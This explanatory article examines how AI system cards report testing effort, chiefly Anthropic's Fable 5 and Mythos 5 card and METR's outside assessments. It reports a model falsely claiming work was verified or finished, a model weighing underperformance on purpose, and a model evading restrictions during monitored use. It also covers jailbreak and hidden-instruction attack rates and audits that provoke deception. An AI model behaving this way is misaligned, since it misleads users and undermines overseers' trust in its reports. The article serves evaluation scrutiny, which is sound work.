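# How system cards and regulatory reports describe the effort behind frontier AI testing

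## What is a system card, and what counts as evaluation effort?

A system card is a public document in which an AI developer describes a model's testing and safeguards at release. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) publish one with most major launches, though some call it a model card or a technical report. A typical card contains results on dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and on how the model handles harmful requests, along with the developer's reasons for thinking it can release the model.

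Evaluation effort is what went into producing those results: the range of risks and tasks tested, the time, people, and computing power used, the testers' access to the model, and the work of getting the model to show what it can do. It matters because testers with a few days and a plain chat window can miss abilities that testers with a month and better tools would find.

Developers now publish system cards routinely. In November 2026, the recent entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page included cards for an image generator and a cybersecurity model, and several addenda for variants of GPT-6. Developers also revise cards after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. By the end of that month, it had rewritten parts of the alignment section, corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, and added appendices on two further models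 and a line of always-on agents. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI reworded a passage of the next major card on launch day. Because the text can change, quotations from a card should include the version's date.

### From two pages to three hundred

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a record of one to two pages. Commercial face recognition systems had made disproportionate errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women, and people discovered such faults only after companies had deployed the systems. The proposed card has nine sections (model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, caveats and recommendations) and breaks accuracy down by group. Its template includes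 the model's version and the test data, but not the number of testers or the hours they spent. Few readers would have missed that information for the paper's two examples, a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments, because testing them meant running a labelled dataset through the model and counting errors.

A model card covers one model, but a product often combines several models with other software. *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (Meta, 2022) therefore presented a "system card" for the whole process that ranks posts in an Instagram feed. OpenAI wrote a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2, which the later *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to, and published one for GPT-4 in March 2023.

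OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, 60 pages long according to a commenter in the LessWrong thread *GPT-4*, already describes some of the effort behind the model's testing. OpenAI had engaged more than 50 experts and had begun recruiting outside testers in August 2022, the month the model finished training. Much of their work was red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to produce harmful behaviour or defeat safeguards. OpenAI put image input and custom fine-tuning out of scope, but dealt with image input later in 2023 in its *GPTV System Card*. It conceded that its choice of testers favoured people with higher education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. The number of experts doesn't show how much testing they did, since each could have worked for an afternoon or a month.

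By June 2026 system cards had grown fivefold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to at least 316 pages, going by its table of contents. (Both are the same underlying model, released for general use as Fable with extra safeguards and to vetted partners as Mythos without some of them.) More than 50 of those pages cover general capability benchmarks, which are standardised tests of skills such as coding and mathematics, so length is a poor guide to how much a reader learns about safety testing.

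The growth has also been uneven. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the safety sections of cards for models whose weights anyone can download frequently warn broadly about harmful content without describing any testing protocol. The company that made a model was a better predictor of whether its card included safety language than the model's popularity was.

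### Four documents that readers confuse

A developer may describe its testing in a system card, a safety framework, a risk report or a report to a regulator, so details about effort that are missing from one document may appear in another.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy. It names capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, and sets out when the developer commits to testing for them. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework among its examples. To find out what happened with a particular model, a reader can look in its system card.

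Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which cover all of its models at the time and their safeguards, and do not necessarily accompany each launch. A system card covers one new model and how it changes the latest risk assessment. It can be hard to understand one document without the other. For example, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report about the change.

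The law also calls for some reports. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report), and California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a frontier model.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An exercise in Anthropic's June 2026 card begins with a threat model, which describes who might do what harm with the AI model and what currently stops them. Anthropic wanted to know whether a well-resourced team could use Mythos 5 in place of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. A developer could describe the effort behind this stage by stating which experts it consulted, for how long, and which scenarios it set aside.

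Evaluation effort also includes choosing the tasks. Testers cannot have people build a weapon, so Anthropic chose a beneficial problem of similar difficulty: designing a complete strategy to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered version of the rice blast fungus. A report should state how many tasks there were, who wrote them, and how much of the threat they represent. In this case, readers have to judge how well one problem in plant biology represents weapons work.

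Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, more computing time or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task). Anthropic paired each of six PhD-level biologists with a specialist in using language models. In other tests it used a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals, because a refusal can look like inability. The biologists' teams used the final Mythos 5 because the rice problem was unlikely to trigger refusals.

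The runs took 16 hours. Three of the two-person teams included a plant pathology specialist, and three included a general microbiologist. For an automated test, the equivalent details would be the number of attempts per task and the computing power used for each attempt.

Independent experts then scored the plans for scientific quality and feasibility. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and the graders estimated that the same work without AI would have taken 40 to 95 working days. Anthropic took the ranking as a sign that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to show whether that advantage disappeared or only shrank. A reader would also want to know how many graders there were, whether they knew which team wrote each plan, and how closely they agreed.

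Before anyone relies on a result, staff can check it by reading transcripts for broken tools, refusals or signs that the model held back on purpose, and by rerunning doubtful cases. The effort spent on checking can be measured by the share of transcripts that someone read and the number of repeat runs. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of its model considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks, and judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Errors still get through. OpenAI, for example, corrected its health scores almost three weeks after launch.

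The release decision comes last. At Anthropic, subject experts write up the findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides. The company concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It released Fable 5 with filters on frontier biology research. A report could state which results were available when the decision was made and how long the decision-makers had to study them.

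### The dimensions of effort

Two papers have sorted such facts before. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) proposes that every evaluation report state who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, what safeguards there were against conflicts of interest, and what review the evaluation received. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) focuses on evaluators outside the developer, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). It treats access to the model, information about it, and time as separate categories.

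For reading system cards, eight dimensions cover most of what a developer could disclose.

| Dimension | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which risks, tasks, model versions and safeguards the testers covered, and which they did not | OpenAI left image input out of the GPT-4 card |
| Access window | Calendar time during which a tester could use the model before release | Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues note |
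| Working time | Hours or days a tester actually spent testing | Teams in Anthropic's rice exercise had 16 hours |
| People and expertise | How many testers, with what skills | Seven PhD chemists with Mythos 5 and three with only the internet took part in a trial on chemical agents |
| Computing power | How many attempts, and how much computation for each | OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's resistance to one kind of attack by the attacker's number of attempts |
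| Elicitation | Work done to bring out full ability | Anthropic's biology testers generally had extended thinking, web search and research tools |
| Depth of access | What a tester could see and change | Anthropic has external evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both |
| Snapshot tested | Which saved version of the model the testers used | Anthropic's biology red teamers used an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5 |

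The access window is easy to confuse with working time. A tester with three weeks of access may have worked for four days, so a developer that reports only the three weeks has given an upper limit on working time. The chemists' trial in the table is an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help, so its head count means little unless the developer reports the size of each group.

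Testers' access to a model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access lets testers find dangerous abilities that they would miss by sampling outputs, though it raises the risk of leaks and takes up company staff time.

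Which snapshot is tested matters because a model keeps changing during training. Anthropic wrote that it expected the earlier helpful-only snapshot and the final Mythos 5 to have broadly similar risk-relevant capabilities, but it did not compare them directly. The expectation is plausible, but several of the card's biological findings depend on it.

No settled format exists for reporting any of this. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency NIST that closed in March 2026, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". In August, NIST (2026) sought comments on a further draft, this time also from people who use evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists.

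### Same score, different effort

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the model passes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Readers can't compare two models' scores without knowing how many attempts testers made per request. Suppose an attempt succeeds 10% of the time against model A and 1% of the time against model B. If testers try once per request against A and ten times against B, both models score about 90%, even though each attempt is ten times as likely to succeed against A. With ten attempts per request, A would score about 35%. These figures assume that attempts are independent. In practice, attackers learn from failures and some requests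 stay safe however often anyone tries, so real scores will change differently as attempts increase.

In tests of dangerous ability, more effort tends to raise the score instead. Anthropic's chemistry testers got more out of Mythos 5 the more expertise and elicitation they brought to it. Thin testing therefore tends to favour the developer in both cases, by making safeguards look stronger and the model look less capable. But Charnock and colleagues point out that extra time and access can also expose false alarms, because testers can rerun a surprising result and find that they had overestimated the model.

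Evaluations can differ as much in method as in the amount of work. The Frontier Model Forum describes one kind of assessment in which a developer runs benchmarks on a new model and compares the scores with those of an older model that it already considers safe. In another, novices carry out simulated attack steps, some with the model and some without. The benchmarks are comparatively quick to run, while the simulation requires recruiting and supervising participants and takes much longer. A developer can use either method to conclude that a model is below the threshold.

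## What do developers report about their own testing?

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes both quick benchmarks and slow exercises with recruited participants. The company ran most of these evaluations in-house, though it doesn't give the share. Internal and external testing are also hard to separate, because some in-house tests relied on partners. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, collaborated on two of the biology tests and graded the answers to one of them, and the consultancy Deloitte supplied a panel of red teamers. But Anthropic decided what the results meant and how much to report about the work behind them.

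### Exercises with people

The best-documented exercise is the crop-protection task, which took 192 person-hours if both members of all six teams worked the full 16 hours. Anthropic regards it as the strongest sign that Mythos 5 could substitute for world-leading specialists. Two generalist teams finished first and second, but this would happen by chance one time in five if all six teams were equally good.

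Anthropic gives no working time for its other exercises with biologists and chemists. In the biology uplift trial, five teams of three used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios. Each team had a PhD biologist, a person with operational expertise and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. The card describes no comparison group without the model, so "uplift" here means how much participants and graders estimated that the model helped the teams.

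The chemistry trial did have a comparison group, three chemists who had only the internet, and Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over them. If Anthropic means "significant" statistically, the result must have been lopsided, because there were so few chemists. Matching each of the seven who had the model with each of these three gives 21 pairs. To reach the 5% level on a standard one-sided rank test, the chemist with the model would have to score higher in at least 19 of them. Readers can't check whether this happened, because Anthropic says only that uplift "clustered at moderate" and doesn't publish the ten scores.

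The effort behind the red-teaming panels is even harder to judge, because Anthropic doesn't state how many specialists took part or how long they spent. Internal and external specialists probed the model across every stage of developing a biological or chemical weapon and scored its help on standard rubrics. Anthropic reports that two biology experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better, but they could have been two of three experts or two of twenty. The red teamers also graded the feasibility of scenarios they had guided the model to produce. They found the scenarios largely feasible, but may have been less critical because they had helped create them.

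The largest head count in the biology chapter is 57, which counts the people who provided a human baseline for an RNA design task, not people who tested Mythos 5. Dyno has been collecting their results since 2018 and instructed each person to spend no more than two to three hours. The baseline makes the model's score more meaningful because Anthropic can compare it with those of strong candidates from the American job market in machine learning for biology. However, the effort behind the baseline was mostly work that Dyno did before Mythos 5 existed.

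### Automated tests

In the RNA task, a model receives sequences with scores for some undisclosed property. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score highly. Anthropic ran each model eight times, allowing two hours of tool use, a graphics processor (GPU) and a million tokens per attempt. (A token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes.)

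Anthropic also ran a version in which each model could read eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview, its previous most capable model, and had higher limits of 24 hours and two million tokens. Mythos 5 improved on every measure except its predictions across all sequences. This suggests that a single short attempt understates what the model can do, but Anthropic added the reports and raised the limits together, so readers can't tell which change helped.

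The other Dyno test comes closest to having a computing budget. Models had to predict which of 1,000 modified virus shells would assemble properly. The shells were of a harmless kind used to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic gave each model eight attempts under each of five conditions, such as with or without access to a ready-made protein model. Each attempt could last up to 24 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU, and use up to two million tokens. Each model's forty attempts could therefore use at most 960 GPU-hours and 80 million tokens. Actual use may have been far lower, because models could stop once they predicted that further work would not help. The GPU-hours exclude the hardware that ran Mythos 5.

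In June 2026, after finding a fault in earlier runs, Anthropic repeated its test of how well models can speed up the training of a small language model. It gave each of ten models roughly 30 trials and excluded "a small number" of invalid ones without stating how many.

The number of trials can also differ within a single comparison. ExploitBench tests how well models can exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 five trials per flaw, but Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only three. Anthropic calculated one of its two measures from three trials per flaw for every model, so that measure compares the models fairly. It also ran the test with and without software that prompted a model to keep trying if it gave up early. The prompting raised Mythos 5's average from 10.44 to 10.75 of the 16 possible steps towards a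 full exploit, so giving up early had little effect on its score.

Anthropic also reports in the cybersecurity chapter that it ran one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks in which the model had to reproduce a known software flaw, and 250 trials at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. These figures describe the tests well enough that another team with the task set could in principle run the same procedure.

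The alignment assessment, which looks for deception, sabotage and other unwanted behaviour, relied heavily on AI models as testers. For the main part, Anthropic ran about 2,900 sessions per model, starting from about 1,450 scenario descriptions. In each session, an AI investigator set up a situation and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and another AI model judged the result. Anthropic used two investigators, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 itself, and reports that they generally agreed. Their agreement is reassuring, but they and the judge were all Claude models, so they could share blind spots.

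Anthropic writes that experts inspected "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts by hand, out of tens or hundreds of thousands that it generated, and that the assessment drew on over a hundred hours of expert time. These ranges are too wide to give more than a rough estimate of the time spent on each transcript. If the experts read a thousand transcripts in a hundred hours and did nothing else, they had six minutes for each, but "over a hundred" could also mean several hundred hours, which would have given them more time.

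The table shows what Anthropic reports about nine of its tests. A dash means Anthropic doesn't give that detail with the test's description.

| What the test covers | Participants or trials | Hours | Dates | Computing limits | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop protection | 6 two-person teams | 16 | — | — | Final Mythos 5 |
| Biology uplift | 5 three-person teams | — | — | — | Earlier helpful-only snapshot |
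| Chemistry uplift | 7 chemists with the model, 3 with internet only | — | — | — | Earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| RNA design | 8 attempts per model | 2 per attempt | — | A GPU and 1 million tokens per attempt | Final Mythos 5 |
| Virus-shell prediction | 40 attempts per model | Up to 24 per attempt | — | One H100 and 2 million tokens per attempt | Final Mythos 5 |
| Speeding up model training | About 30 trials per model | — | June 2026 | One fixed processor type | Final, by default |
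| ExploitBench | 5 trials on each of 41 flaws, in two versions | — | — | 300 turns per trial | Mythos 5 without safeguards |
| Alignment audit | About 2,900 sessions per model | Over 100 expert hours for the whole alignment assessment | — | — | Final, by default |
| Review of everyday use | 886 uses | — | — | — | Nearly final version |

Developers report more of these details for automated tests than for exercises with people. This is probably because the software needs a limit on turns or tokens before it can run, so the number already exists when someone writes the system card. In an exercise with a chemist, for example, the developer doesn't need to record how long the chemist worked unless it plans to report the time.

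### Which version of the model

Anthropic states that results come from the final versions of Mythos 5 or Fable 5 unless it specifies otherwise, which lets readers assign a version to every test. But the exceptions include much of the evidence on dangerous abilities, such as the red teaming, the uplift trials and the automated tests on known biological weapons, which all used an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

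Anthropic checked whether this stand-in, a helpful-only snapshot, behaved normally by running a lighter version of the alignment audit, with about 1,450 sessions, a single investigator and a limit of 50 investigator actions per session. It found few significant shifts. One was that the model's actions matched its stated views less well, since it would recognise that helping was wrong and then help anyway. The audit examined only the model's motives, not its skill at biology.

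According to the card, Anthropic also tested other substitutes for the final model. It used a helpful-only variant to test whether the model could run online influence campaigns, and a nearly final version for its review of everyday use. It used another version to study whether the model thinks about how training software will grade it, and warned that this version's differences from the final model could significantly change the results. Outside testers also often worked with pre-release checkpoints.

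Anthropic concentrated its alignment testing on Mythos 5. It ran a smaller set of about 440 sessions on Fable 5, the version the public can use, with safeguards switched on. Those safeguards redirect some requests to Opus 4.8, which happened at least once in over half of the conversations in that set. The Fable 5 results therefore partly reflect the behavior of a different model.

Anthropic reports no cybersecurity capability scores for Fable 5. It argues that Fable's safeguards consistently intervene on such tasks, so users get roughly the capabilities of Opus 4.8. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes on ExploitBench, which supports the argument, but they did so after an average of 27 turns. A reader might want to know how far the model had got by then.

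Test results can depend on which version of the safeguards is tested. In a test of whether hidden instructions on web pages could hijack Mythos 5, attacks succeeded in 6.5% of attempts with the safeguards then in use and in none with an updated set, which Anthropic was still planning to introduce when it published the system card.

### Dates, staff time and computing power

The chapters on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, safeguards, agents and alignment contain a few partial dates but no start and end dates for any evaluation. Anthropic dates the repeated training test to June 2026 and published the card on June 9, so it must have run those trials no more than nine days before publication. It describes its results for Fable 5 with safeguards as a snapshot of early June. These dates suggest that testing continued almost until the release, but they don't show when it began or how long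 staff had to examine late results.

Anthropic also gives no total for staff time in the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity chapters. The hundred-odd expert hours cover only the alignment assessment. Anthropic doesn't give a total for computing power either, whether in money, GPU-hours or tokens. A reader can add up ceilings for a few tests, as above, but Anthropic reports no such limits for most of the work by AI investigators and judges.

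Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training and considers the trend when it assesses the model's risk, but it doesn't state how many snapshots it tested for this release. It also asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the alignment chapter with internal discussions, and published the resulting review. The review describes the chapter as fair but notes that it doesn't cover every problem the company found and fixed during development. Two models with similar reported results could therefore have gone through very different amounts of testing and repair.

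### Tests that Anthropic dropped or cut down

The card is more informative about tests that Anthropic decided not to run. Anthropic left out Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, because recent models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. It ran only part of a published test suite on how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning, because it found that the rest produced effects too small to be informative on recent Claude models. It no longer reports half of a benchmark on malicious instructions, because that half concerns malicious users and the relevant section of the card covers attacks by third parties.

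Some tests are smaller than their names suggest. To see whether the model behaves worse when it is less aware of being tested, Anthropic suppressed the related internal signals. It did this on only 200 scenarios, chosen because models often mention testing in them. A new test of conversations about elections was not yet part of the formal suite, so policy experts reviewed an initial set of cases and described what they saw. For disordered eating, Anthropic scores single replies but relies on a qualitative review for longer conversations.

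In its biology chapter, Anthropic reports that it could not build the model's biological designs in a laboratory to test whether they work, so experts had to judge them on paper. The company names this as a limitation on its conclusion about novel weapons.

Disclosures like these deserve some credit, because when a developer drops a test without saying so, readers have to find the gap by comparing system cards. Still, readers can see only the omissions that Anthropic chose to mention, and they have no list of planned tests to check against the completed ones.

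### Comparing developers

The scores in a system card are a poor basis for comparing companies. Anthropic generally takes other companies' scores from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards, and only sometimes runs the tests itself. Two scores in the same row may therefore come from tests that used different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts.

The number of attempts alone can change how models compare. The security company Gray Swan tested how often instructions hidden in emails, documents and other material could hijack a model. Anthropic reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against each of Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Given a hundred attempts, an attacker succeeded 4.8% of the time against Mythos 5, 6.1% against Mythos Preview and 9.6% against Opus 4.8. The single-attempt results did not show this twofold difference between Mythos 5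 and Opus 4.8.

The nonprofit Meridian Labs and UK AISI made a fairer comparison by running Petri, an open-source tool related to the alignment audit, on models from several developers. They used the same 173 scenarios for each model, and judge models from three companies scored every transcript. Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models as the best behaved on nearly all measures. The test is more limited, though, because Petri has no real tools and relies entirely on simulated users.

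It is unclear how much thinner Petri's coverage is. Anthropic writes that Petri has about a quarter as many scenarios as its own audit, but 173 is closer to an eighth of 1,450. If Petri's two investigator models each ran every scenario, they would produce 346 sessions, which is about a quarter of 1,450, so the company may have compared Petri's sessions with the audit's scenarios. This possible error doesn't affect the results, but it shows how easily a statement about effort becomes ambiguous when it lacks a unit.

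### From fixed tests to judgement

A fixed test saturates when models score so high that further improvement no longer shows, or no longer matters for the decision the test informs. Most of the tests that Anthropic once used to rule out dangerous abilities in AI research have saturated.

For these rule-out tests, Anthropic chose tasks that a model would need to manage before it could meaningfully speed up AI research. A model that failed them probably lacked that ability. Such tests stop being useful once models pass them, because completing a short, well-defined task does not show that a model can do a researcher's job.

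Mythos 5 passed all but one of the tasks. On a task to make code run faster, for example, it achieved a 431-fold speed-up, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of human work. The task it failed was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. It passed 85.3% of the complex checks, short of the 90% needed to pass. Anthropic still publishes some of these scores to show the trend, but no longer relies on them to decide whether a model has crossed its threshold.

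The decision now depends on two other questions. The first is whether the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic judged that the model does not seem close to this, based mainly on staff's extensive use of it in their daily work before its release. To support this judgment, the company sampled 886 everyday uses and had Claude search the transcripts for clear problems and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, then group the problems into clusters. In 41 uses the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one published example, the model told a user that it had verified a revenue report from end to end, but it had never run the report, which failed as soon as the user tried it.

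These examples give a better sense of the model's weaknesses than a benchmark score would, but they are weaker evidence about whether it can replace people. Anthropic doesn't report how often human engineers make similar mistakes, so the 41 cases can't be compared with a human baseline. It also used AI to find the problems and chose the published examples partly for their severity.

The argument relies mostly on employees' daily use of the model. Anthropic calls this use extensive but gives no figures, such as how many employees used the model or for how many weeks, and doesn't say whether any of them disagreed with the conclusion. Daily use may have been the most thorough test in the card, since skilled people doing real work will run into weaknesses that no test designer thought of, but readers can't verify that without more detail.

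The second question is whether AI has dramatically sped up Anthropic's progress. To answer it, Anthropic uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, and the best snapshot of Mythos Preview scored 158.9. Mythos Preview was already above the earlier trend. Anthropic reasons that if that jump had been the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, Mythos 5 should be even further above the trend, but it is above it by a similar amount.

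The reasoning is sensible, but the measurement is imprecise. The gap between the two models is 2.4 points, while the 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4. Anthropic also cites internal measures of how much AI is speeding up its research, but it has published only some of them. Two new models above the line are limited evidence for telling whether this is a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend.

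In biology, too, developers have relied on judgement rather than thresholds, sometimes to reach a more cautious conclusion. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of two long virology tasks, below both Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for a notable score and Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic treated the drop as unimportant because it found that the answers were shorter and left out small steps that earn points under the scoring guide. It assumes that Mythos 5 can help with known biological weapons unless compelling evidence shows otherwise.

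Novel weapons are a much closer call, and the evidence is more mixed. Anthropic weighed the crop-protection result, the virus-shell predictions and the red teamers' praise against the model's poor open-ended ideas and poor strategic judgement. It also considered its experience outside the tests, where it has found that models do worse in real work than their scores suggest and that getting the best science out of them still takes a good deal of skill. Both points are reasonable, but the first comes mainly from software engineering, and Anthropic gives no figure in the card for how much weight it put on either.

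This shift from benchmarks to expert judgement affects what a system card can report about effort. Benchmarks have parts that can be counted, such as tasks, attempts and tokens. Developers can also record how many experts they consulted, how many hours the experts spent, what they read and how far they disagreed, but someone has to decide to do so. If developers base more of a decision on judgement without keeping these records, a card can contain more numbers than earlier cards but fewer about the evidence behind the decision.

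The same problem affects Anthropic's reporting on its own staff's use of the model. The company says that Mythos 5 got round restrictions in less than 0.01% of the completions (individual model outputs) it monitored, but not how many it monitored. That rate would mean fewer than 100 cases in one million completions, or fewer than 10,000 in 100 million. A low rate across a very large sample would be strong evidence that the model behaved well and that the monitors worked hard, but readers can't draw either conclusion without the total.

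Under its own policy, Anthropic may also go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold once it has put in place the safeguards that the threshold would require. This is a sensible use of staff time, because the answer would no longer change what the company does. It also means that the amount of published testing on a risk can shrink as the risk becomes more real.

### What came after the release

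Anthropic dated the card June 9, 2026, and revised it twice that month. Two of the corrections concern how it ran its tests. On June 11, it changed the reported setting at which Fable 5 did best in a simulated vending-machine business from "max effort" to "high effort". On June 25, it removed a description of a grading change in another capability test, because the runs behind the published scores did not yet include that change. Both corrections are small, but they show that a card can misdescribe its method even when its scores are right. The June 25 revision also changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match the chapter it summarised.

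Some analysis was not ready when Fable 5 was released. Anthropic put off a full review of the risk from novel biological weapons to a later risk report, even though it called this risk higher than for any previous model. Its next major system card cites a risk report from August. If that is the report Anthropic meant, the review appeared at least seven weeks after the public could use Fable 5. UK AISI was also still testing the model's cybersecurity safeguards when Fable 5's card came out.

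The pace of releases helps to explain why. This was Anthropic's fourth card since April, after those for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and the company published the card for the next model in the series, Fable 5.1, twelve weeks later, on September 1. A LessWrong review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, describes the first three as very similar documents and skips whatever had changed little. Reusing tests saves work and makes it easier to compare models. But a reader who wants to know how Anthropic built its virology tasks has to go back to older cards, and faults can persist. While preparing the Fable 5 card, the company discovered that software errors had slightly affected the biology scores it had published for Opus 4.8.

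## How much time do outside testers get, and who says so?

Developers disclose more about testing time when outsiders do the testing. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, had access for 10 business days. It also reports that the red-teaming company Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours attacking the model's safeguards. In the June card, Anthropic gave few such figures for its own staff.

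The figures for outside testers are also patchy. The table shows what Anthropic reports about those it names in both cards' sections on AI research, hacking and cybersecurity safeguards.

| Release | Tester | What they tested | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | METR | Mythos 5's ability to do AI research | Not stated |
| June 2026 | UK AISI | Mythos 5's hacking ability | Not stated |
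| June 2026 | UK AISI | Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days; unfinished at release |
| June 2026 | Trajectory Labs | Safeguards like Fable 5's, mostly on Opus 4.8 | Five days adapting one attack, about five days on another |
| June 2026 | 10a Labs | Safeguards like Fable 5's, mostly on Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours |
| June 2026 | ALICE | Safeguards like Fable 5's, on Opus 4.8 | Not stated |
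| June 2026 | Entrants in Gray Swan's public contest | Safeguards like Fable 5's, on Opus 4.8 | About 1,000 hours, which Anthropic estimated from some 100,000 attempts |
| September 2026 | METR | Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research | 10 business days of access |
| September 2026 | Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1's safeguards | Roughly 74 hours |
| September 2026 | 10a Labs | Fable 5.1's safeguards | Not stated |
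| September 2026 | Gray Swan | Fable 5.1's safeguards | Not stated |

METR's 10 business days are how long it had access, while Trajectory Labs' 74 hours are time spent working. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the Trajectory Labs team, so the 74 hours could be one person's work over nine days or five people's work over two days.

The units also change from one card to the next. In June, Anthropic reported 10a Labs' hours but not its number of prompts. In September, it reported more than 6,700 prompts but no hours, so a reader can't tell whether 10a Labs did more work for the September card than for the June one.

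### METR's assessments of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

Before the June release, METR assessed whether a snapshot of Mythos 5 could automate AI research, and called the evaluation preliminary. METR is unusually frank about the limits of the work in the excerpt from its report that Anthropic published in the card.

METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a minimal set chosen to give a quick upper bound, meaning a level of difficulty that the model clearly could not manage. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. It still misread some nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on.

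METR could not establish the upper bound. It wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to do this through testing alone.

METR was already short of hard tasks in March 2026. It tested an early version of Mythos Preview that month during a limited window, as The Decoder reported. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR said the estimate was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Another week with Mythos 5 and the same 38 tasks would therefore probably have added little. METR needed time to build harder tasks, either before its access began or during a much longer window.

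METR nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the weaknesses it had observed, the trend across earlier models, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic. It wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. Neither METR's excerpt nor Anthropic's text around it gives the length of METR's access, so readers can't tell whether METR needed a few more days or several more months.

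Anthropic's executive summary says that METR's testing was "consistent with" the company's own conclusion. This is accurate, but someone who reads only the summary won't learn that METR failed to find the upper limit of the model's capabilities.

The September card reports that METR had 10 business days of access, but this access provided only part of METR's evidence. METR wrote that it based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on background knowledge about earlier models and on information from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks the models' research abilities. METR used its access to run three tests that complemented this material. It also drew on a source that it could not disclose.

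Anthropic again described METR's findings as consistent with its own. METR had said in a footnote that it did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

METR can reasonably use a developer's data, since Anthropic can run far more benchmarks than an outsider could in two weeks. But a conclusion that relies on that data is only partly independent, however long the tester had access. METR faced the same difficulty in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it listed assumptions that depended on what OpenAI had told it, including that OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide relevant information.

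### Durations before June 2026

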